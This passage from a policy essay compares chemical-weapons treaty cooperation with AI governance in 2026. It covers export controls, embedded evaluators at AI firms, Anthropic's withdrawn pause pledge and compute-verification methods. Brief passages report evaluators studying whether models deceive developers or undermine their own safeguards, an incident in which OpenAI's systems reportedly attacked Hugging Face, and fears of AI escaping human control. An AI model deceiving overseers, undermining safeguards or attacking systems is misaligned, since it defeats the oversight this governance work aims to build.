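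The order that came out in June was much milder, and only invited developers to show their models to the government before release. Within days, however, the government took a far harder line with Anthropic. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare regards the government's approach as a de facto licensing system.

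This pressure was much stronger than any the chemical companies faced. In 1997 they stood to lose perhaps 1 percent of their exports if the Senate rejected the Convention, and they had years of warning. Anthropic lost its two most advanced products for almost three weeks. A company that has been through this, or has watched a rival go through it, has good reason to want written rules with advance notice and clear limits, which is what the chemical firms bargained for in Geneva. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed that spring to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier.

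But the same government has worked to prevent regulation. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considers cumbersome. Firms that expect a lenient federal law have a reason to wait for it. The American drug companies mostly held back in the 1990s for a similar reason.

The pressure in June also came from one government and fell mainly on one firm, whereas the CMA was responding to a treaty that dozens of governments were negotiating and that would treat every company alike. The condition that governments are set to act is therefore only partly met for AI. Firms cannot assume Washington will leave them alone, but nobody can yet tell them what rules they would be accepting.

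### What the OPCW proposes

The OPCW has also begun to approach AI firms. Its Director-General appointed a group of 15 people from science, the chemical industry and the technology industry, who worked through 2025. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March. Like participants in the 2024 Rabat conference, the group was concerned about AI tools that work out how to make a given molecule. It also worried about automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, because these could carry out a recipe for someone who lacks the hands-on skill.

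The report makes 16 recommendations. Most of them concern the OPCW's own work, such as using AI to read declarations and spot inconsistencies in them, training inspectors in simulated plants and hiring data scientists. Four deal with relations with the outside world:

- strengthen ties with other international bodies and groups that work on AI safety
- keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, watch especially those that anyone can use without an identity check, and warn them about the risks
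- form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals
- draw up a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform, and share it with governments

None of these would oblige an AI company to do anything. The OPCW reaches chemical firms through national laws, but has no such route to software companies. As Sofi points out, it cannot make a developer in San Francisco hand over its test results or consult anyone in The Hague before releasing a model. A member state could pass a law requiring its AI firms to report to its National Authority, but the OPCW's group did not ask for one.

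The proposals still resemble the workshops and plant visits that began the chemical partnership, but those mattered later because governments were negotiating a treaty at the same time. Without similar negotiations, the OPCW's vendor list and workshops may remain only a useful warning service, and the OPCW's shortage of money makes even this service uncertain.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

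The firms have gone furthest in admitting outside assessors. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies approved which private information the public report could include.

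In October Anthropic went further, giving six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools at roughly the level of its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's systems had attacked.

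OpenAI announced its version in November, with four organisations and a narrower task for each, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will look into, including whether training rewards a model for undermining its own safeguards and whether anyone would notice if it tried.
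- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

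Critics told NPR that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

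In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he thinks the company has not kept Altman's promise.

### Whether this is Responsible Care before the audits

Sceptics can point out that the chemical industry invited outsiders to review its members in the 1990s, and that the reviews had little force because the companies controlled them. The comparison depends on who chooses the assessor, who controls what the assessor publishes, and what happens to a firm that does badly.

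| | Who chooses the outsiders | Who controls the findings | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care peer review, 1990s | A consulting firm, for companies that volunteered | The company, which owned the report | Pressure from other members; expulsion in theory |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Bad publicity |
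| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | The assessors publish; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information | Bad publicity |
| OPCW inspection | The OPCW | The OPCW and the host government, in confidence | Action by member governments |

The choice of assessor is the weakest point. Amodei compared his plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit. Goodfire's position is also awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than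 $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

Responsible Care's compulsory audits did not solve this problem because members still hired their own auditors. The OPCW solved it by sending inspectors whom plant managers have no say in choosing.

The AI firms do better on publication. Anthropic gave up any veto and can remove only things like customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

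This openness has already had an effect. NPR reported that a recent METR assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models alarmed people in the field, and some of them called for new regulation. No peer review of a chemical plant is known to have had a similar effect.

Responsible Care's reviewers and auditors looked at management systems, while METR and Apollo test what AI models do, which is more like measuring a plant's emissions.

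On sanctions, though, the sceptics are right. If METR found something alarming at Anthropic, it could publish the finding, and the company could carry on. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, makes a similar point about the June executive order in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). Letting the government look at a model is useful, but accountability also requires standards and a way to judge a company against them. New York's law will bring penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation by a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales.

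Firms could adopt better terms that evaluators and researchers have already set out. Evaluators have their own standard for the minimum conditions of independent work, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fall well short of continuous assessment.

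Escalation would matter most if it led to someone with the power to act, as it does in the nuclear industry. Responsible Care never had anyone with that power. The White House is considering whether to give its accord legal force, and the Illinois audits will be compulsory, so either could fill that gap for AI. Until then, an AI firm that dislikes its assessors' findings can choose not to invite them back.

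## The case that AI firms lack the same reasons

The sceptics expect AI firms' cooperation to stop when it reduces sales. Anthropic and OpenAI can admit outside assessors without giving up anything they sell, but a company that accepted a limit on how capable its models may become would hold back its main product, while its competitors might keep improving theirs. A chemical company that backed the Convention gave up a product it had already stopped making, and its foreign competitors had to follow the same rules.

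Sofi doubts that voluntary arrangements will survive competition and adds that a company can overrule or dismiss the weapons specialists it hires. The best evidence for Sofi's doubt is that Anthropic tried to bind itself and then gave up part of the attempt.

### Two kinds of rule

Whether AI firms sell the banned thing depends on what a rule would ban. One kind of rule would forbid companies from letting their models help anyone make a weapon. Another would limit the models' general abilities, for example by stopping a company from training a stronger model until its safeguards had caught up.

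A ban on helping with weapons costs an AI firm fairly little. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on protections meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The main ones are classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had done this alone and "at reasonable costs", and that some competitors had added similar filters against biological weapons. The filters probably turn away some honest chemists and biologists, but a customer who wants a nerve agent recipe brings in almost no money and could ruin the company's reputation.

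A limit on capability would cost far more. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors who pay that much are presumably counting on models that don't exist yet.

The chemical parallel supports the ban on helping with weapons. The Convention lets a firm make as much thiodiglycol as it can use or sell for ink, and tightly caps only Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no market. A treaty closer to a capability limit would have forbidden chemical companies to build better reactors, which nobody proposed in the Geneva negotiations. The industry also set a discouraging precedent by lobbying against the Geneva Protocol, when poison gas was a recent product.

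The line between the two kinds of rule is less clear in practice than it looks. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether it is, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are also released before such trials finish. Inspectors can weigh a tank of thiodiglycol, but nobody has an equally good measure of how much a model would help someone trying to poison people.

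Strict enough safeguards can also limit capability. Anthropic's earlier policy anticipated that its most dangerous future models would need protection against theft by the best-equipped intelligence services. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security at that level as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. A company that had to meet the standard before training such a model could not train it.

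Even if AI firms kept to a ban on helping with weapons, people could still lose control of a very capable system, which is the danger that worries many critics most. This could happen without a malicious customer. Sofi also finds the voluntary work on weapons uneven, with much more published on whether models could help cause a pandemic than on whether they could help with a chemical attack.

### The withdrawn promise to pause

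Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place before its models reached it.

Anthropic knew that it might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. It hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments would be coordinating the hardest safeguards by the time they came due. This partly worked, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some state laws later required such frameworks.

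On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. The company gave three reasons:

- The levels had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching one did not produce the clear evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act.
- Politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had barely begun.
- Some of the higher requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action.

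It also argued that pausing alone could do harm. If one developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the world could become "less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes this passage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself unless regulators stepped in.

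Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances.

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth much, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. GovAI took Anthropic's reasoning at face value and argued, in a passage that Sofi quotes, that if the problem is collective action, the company should be pushing for stronger regulation. It added that Anthropic's efforts seemed to fall short of what this reasoning implied.

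Anthropic's decision is good evidence that the fourth condition, that the rules also bind rivals, matters to AI firms. Chemical companies faced the problem of rivals not being bound only in a mild form, over inspections.

### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months later Anthropic briefly slowed down by itself after all. Pressure had been building since 9 September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the chief executives of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown.

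On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its protection against theft and its alignment work, which aims to make a model act as people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, as a commenter noted on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

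Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half its lead if it stopped for six weeks and the rival kept going.

The delay looks much smaller as a safety measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's research would continue during it. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and considers it slightly too low.

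The group expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. If it stayed in place for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends requiring by law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

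Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, and the company had been listed for less than two weeks. Still, investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a serious loss, so the delay is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a limit that seriously hurt it.

### Lobbying for and against binding rules

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a short attack on the company with a broad group of signatories. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic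 is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition rare. The coalition had more than 1,000 members by 24 November.

The signatories include Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. They also include Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster technological progress. People with such different aims could agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety was undeserved without agreeing on what any AI company should be required to do.

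The charge that AI firms support regulation out of self-interest resembles Donald Rumsfeld's 1997 argument that big companies can live with rules that hurt their smaller rivals. The record of AI lobbying is more mixed. Companies have fought or weakened state bills, and in September six of them signed the White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

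Anthropic signed that accord too, but its chief executive has since asked for much stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing by government or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The law would let the government block a model's release, or its training or use inside the company. Amodei also wants states to stay free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they obey the law. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the company, strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

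These proposals are hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller competitors, because a power to block training would fall hardest on the companies with the most advanced models. They also include much of what GovAI had asked for. But a proposal commits a company to little until a legislature takes it up, and these come from only one company, whereas the CMA's 1987 commitment represented nearly all American chemical production.

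Amodei also answers the problem of rivals by arguing that competition can raise standards. He says that recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good trade, because rivals then copy the racing as well as the safety practices.

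### Chinese models and American chips

A federal law could bind every American developer but not their Chinese competitors, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the model and remove its safeguards. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones did not, customers might be able to download an equally good model for free.

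The Convention restricted trade in listed chemicals with states that stayed out. Customs officers cannot stop someone from downloading an AI model, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which somebody has to make, ship and house. American companies design the best ones, and the US government already controls who may buy them. Controls on AI chips are therefore the most plausible counterpart to the treaty's trade penalties.

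The government tightened these controls in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop this. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced chips that go into data centres providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, because officials fear that chips sent there may end up in China.

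The chip controls, though, give China no reason to join an agreement, because the United States uses them to protect its lead and would not lift them if China signed. A country could escape the Convention's trade restrictions by joining the treaty. The chip controls would work the same way only if the United States offered to relax them in return for limits it could check. Amodei wants both coordination with China and firm export controls, and backs three bills on chips. The two aims conflict if chips are the main thing China wants from a deal.

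The offer may also be losing its value. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that China had ordered few of them while it built up its own industry. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, access to the best ones might still tempt Beijing.

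The treaty's penalties also threatened American exporters. Chip controls put no such pressure on American AI developers, and may make it easier for them to wait by holding back their foreign rivals. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point to a gentler incentive in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The OPCW helps its members with the peaceful uses of chemistry, and an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications with its members.

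### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping's summit in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The next day, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

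Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

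None of this limits what a company may train or sell, or lets either country check on the other. The United States and the Soviet Union had got further on chemical weapons with their 1989 memorandum on data and verification, but the treaty still took three more years to settle. The agreement on military decisions does resemble the Convention in restricting a use rather than the technology itself.

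*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives one reason for the slow progress. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, after the atomic bombing of Japan had made the danger plain to everyone, whereas in 2024 experts still disagreed about whether and when AI would pose a comparable threat. The incidents and resignations of 2026 have narrowed that disagreement but not settled it.

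Wasil also has doubts about enforcement. When the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher action in the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so neither could count on the council to punish the other for breaking an AI agreement.

### Chemical companies were divided too

Defenders of the parallel can reply that chemical companies looked no more cooperative at the same stage. The CMA committed to the treaty only after the Soviet Union had accepted inspections, and the world's producers were still divided two years later. On this reading, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because no government had restricted its competitors, and it would accept a limit that applied to everyone.

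The reply is persuasive about rivals within the United States. A handful of companies train the most advanced American models, so one federal law could bind them all, and at least one of them is asking for such a law. The reply is much weaker about China. By the late 1980s the American government wanted to get rid of chemical weapons, but it now wants to defend its lead in AI. Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

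The reply does not help with the first condition either. Governments never had to persuade chemical companies to sell less of their main products, so the chemical industry's history has no example of companies agreeing to do that. Amodei's proposed law also does not rely on such agreement, since the government could stop a training run without the company's consent.

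## Whether an AI developer could be inspected like a chemical plant

An AI developer's most valuable secret is its model's weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training and stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file has the model. AI developers are therefore more like the drug companies of the 1990s, which feared the theft of their microbes, than like chemical companies.

The fifth condition for cooperation, that firms can protect their trade secrets, therefore depends on whether outsiders can check what a company did with its computers without ever holding its weights, code or data. Solving this technical problem would give AI firms one less reason to refuse inspectors. Without a solution, even a willing firm would risk its main product by letting them in. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't show that the problem is solved, because the companies chose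 them. A treaty inspectorate would choose its own people, some of them perhaps from rival countries.

### What a developer would declare

Chemical plants declare tonnes of chemicals, and most proposals for AI would have developers declare computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and computing power is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they perform. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that computing power suits regulators because large training runs need power-hungry buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can control who buys the chips, and the operations can be counted.

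European law puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But companies supply that figure themselves, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, concludes that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what those checks would have to cover. Inspectors would need to confirm that the company trained its models as it said, that its test results are genuine, that it has accounted for all the computing at its known data centres, and that it has no other data centres. The OPCW checks much the same things at a chemical plant, apart from the test results, which have no real chemical equivalent.

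### Where the threshold would go

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have banned its training.

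In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer a threshold based on computing power to one based on testing a model for dangerous abilities, because tests can only find dangers that somebody has thought to look for. Testing might seem more direct, but a limit on computing power also applies before the model exists.

Such a limit goes out of date. A tonne of mustard agent takes as much thiodiglycol today as it did in 1997, but better training methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability in AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel would lower the limit when a new model matched the best earlier one on a broad set of tests while using less computing. Ansari adds that a limit on training misses the ability that a finished model gains when it computes for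 longer on each answer.

### An inspection of an invented developer

Imagine a developer with one large data centre of 50,000 chips and six small ones of 500 chips each. It has just finished training a model at the large site, where every chip worked for three months. The small sites run finished models for customers and host experiments. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, the sites compare as follows:

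| | Large data centre | Each small data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 500 |
| Power needed | About 50 megawatts | About 0.5 megawatts |
| Most operations possible in three months | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Could exceed Europe's 10²⁵ threshold | Yes | No |
| Could exceed MIRI's proposed 10²⁴ ban | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 10²⁵, the company would declare its new model and inspectors could ignore the small sites. Under MIRI's draft, the training run would have been illegal, and every small site would need monitoring because it has far more than 16 chips. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether inspectors monitor one building or seven.

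Inspectors at the large site would start by counting chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every advanced chip carry a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the company's declared inventory. If the company bought 53,400 chips and the seven sites hold 53,000, it would have to explain the other 400, which may have failed, gone back to the supplier or been sold. An inspector at a thiodiglycol plant makes the same comparison in tonnes. American and Russian inspectors also counted warheads and bombers under the New START treaty, which allowed each side 18 visits a year.

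The harder task is to find out what the chips did. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors read the chips' activity logs and the records of the training run, look for signs of tampering, and interview staff. Inspectors could also make a rough check using the electricity meter, since the energy a site uses can be converted into an approximate number of operations. If that number far exceeded the declared work, the site would need to explain why. But a climate simulation can produce meter readings much like those of AI training, and according to Ansari no published study shows how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

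A more exact method resembles taking a sample from a tank. During training, the company would regularly save a snapshot of the partly trained model and record which data it used next. Inspectors would pick a few intervals between snapshots, repeat the training for those intervals on a computer they trusted, and check whether they got the same next snapshot. Researchers have published protocols for this, but Ansari says the method still needs research and development. Inspectors would also want to know what data went into the model, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that the methods for proving this are not ready to use.

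The six small sites are the AI equivalent of OCPFs, the many plants that make unlisted chemicals. Inspectors could count 500 chips in an afternoon, but they would struggle to show that the company had declared every such site. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look too much like other commercial buildings, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records to find them. But the research group Epoch AI could trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them.

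Random visits, which the OPCW uses for OCPFs, would also reach only a small share of data centres each year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. At 241 visits a year, the OPCW's target for 2027, inspectors would need between 40 and 125 years to visit each one once, although many do no AI work. Baker and colleagues avoid the problem by covering only companies that use thousands of chips for months. They admit that a powerful model might be dangerous even if run on a small scale.

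### Managed access to a file

Managers at a chemical plant can cover a temperature display before inspectors walk past it, but inspectors who have to test an AI model need the model itself to run. The simplest arrangement would be to keep the weights on the company's computers and let the inspectors send questions to the model. The inspectors would then have to trust the company to connect them to the right model.

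Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way round this that uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. It does not reveal what the file contains, but if the company later produces the file, anyone can compute the string again and confirm that nothing has changed. The procedure would have four steps:

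1. While the chips work, security features on the chips or devices in the data centre's network record commitments for the code, data and weights.
2. The company later sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, and then run the agreed checks. The inspectors can keep some of their tests secret from the company.
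4. Only the results leave the building.

At the hypothetical developer, inspectors would learn that the model in the neutral data centre was the one trained at the large site, that its training run used 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and how it scored. They would never see the weights. Chemical inspectors work under a similar restriction when their instruments report only listed chemicals.

But nobody has built such a data centre, and Harack and colleagues list planning one as research still to be done. Both sides would have to inspect its hardware and software, the company to check that nothing copied its files and the inspectors to check that nothing falsified the results. A building that held several companies' model weights would also attract the best-equipped spies, and RAND thinks no company can currently protect against them. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback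 of their own draft treaty.

The fifth condition is therefore only partly met for AI. A developer could already let inspectors count its chips with little risk, but it has no tested way to let them check a model without exposing it.

Governments have secrets in data centres, as they did in chemical facilities during the treaty talks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military installations and other computing, so that inspectors would see less that is unrelated to the agreement.

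### Which tools are ready

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 hardware-level measures and rates how close each is to use. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published research, and secret work may be further ahead. The table gives some of the main ones:

| Measure | What it would show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many chips a site has, and of what kind | Deployable now |
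| Power monitoring | Whether a site does a great deal of computing | Deployable now, for rough estimates |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a training run used | Needs research and development |
| Re-running parts of the training | Whether the run matched its declaration | Needs research and development |
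| Joint electronic approval by several governments | That all of them agreed to a run before it began | Speculative |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

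The measures a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so work that began now would produce results in the early 2030s. The method also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, since governments could require those companies to add the meters. Ansari expects this concentration to last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036, which leaves almost no time to spare.

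There is a precedent for chips that report on their own use. Wasil and colleagues point out that Nvidia has sold graphics cards that could detect when their owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But millions of AI chips already in service have no such feature.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic because they would put much of the equipment in separate devices that monitor the chips already in use. Each side could inspect these devices or help to make them, whereas no one can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think companies might design and install the devices after several months of focused work, and that five years of serious effort would make rules on data centres verifiable. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect determined states to be able to defeat both on-chip and separate hardware until researchers have solved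 a long list of problems. They say whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start much sooner.

Some of the outside devices have reached the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current an Nvidia H200 chip draws to check what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. However, checking one chip on a test bench is much easier than checking 50,000 in a hostile country's data centre.

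Export controls could provide the next test. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that American officials could use location checks and video inspections to see where exported chips end up, and learn which methods would work under a wider agreement. American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that finding methods acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

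Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous monitoring the main safeguard, with site visits as a backup. A network would collect data on power use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual reading could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the public accusation that has probably deterred states from requesting one under the Convention. But governments would have to agree in advance to open their data centres to inspectors after an automated alert, and many would probably refuse.

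### Differences that better hardware would not remove

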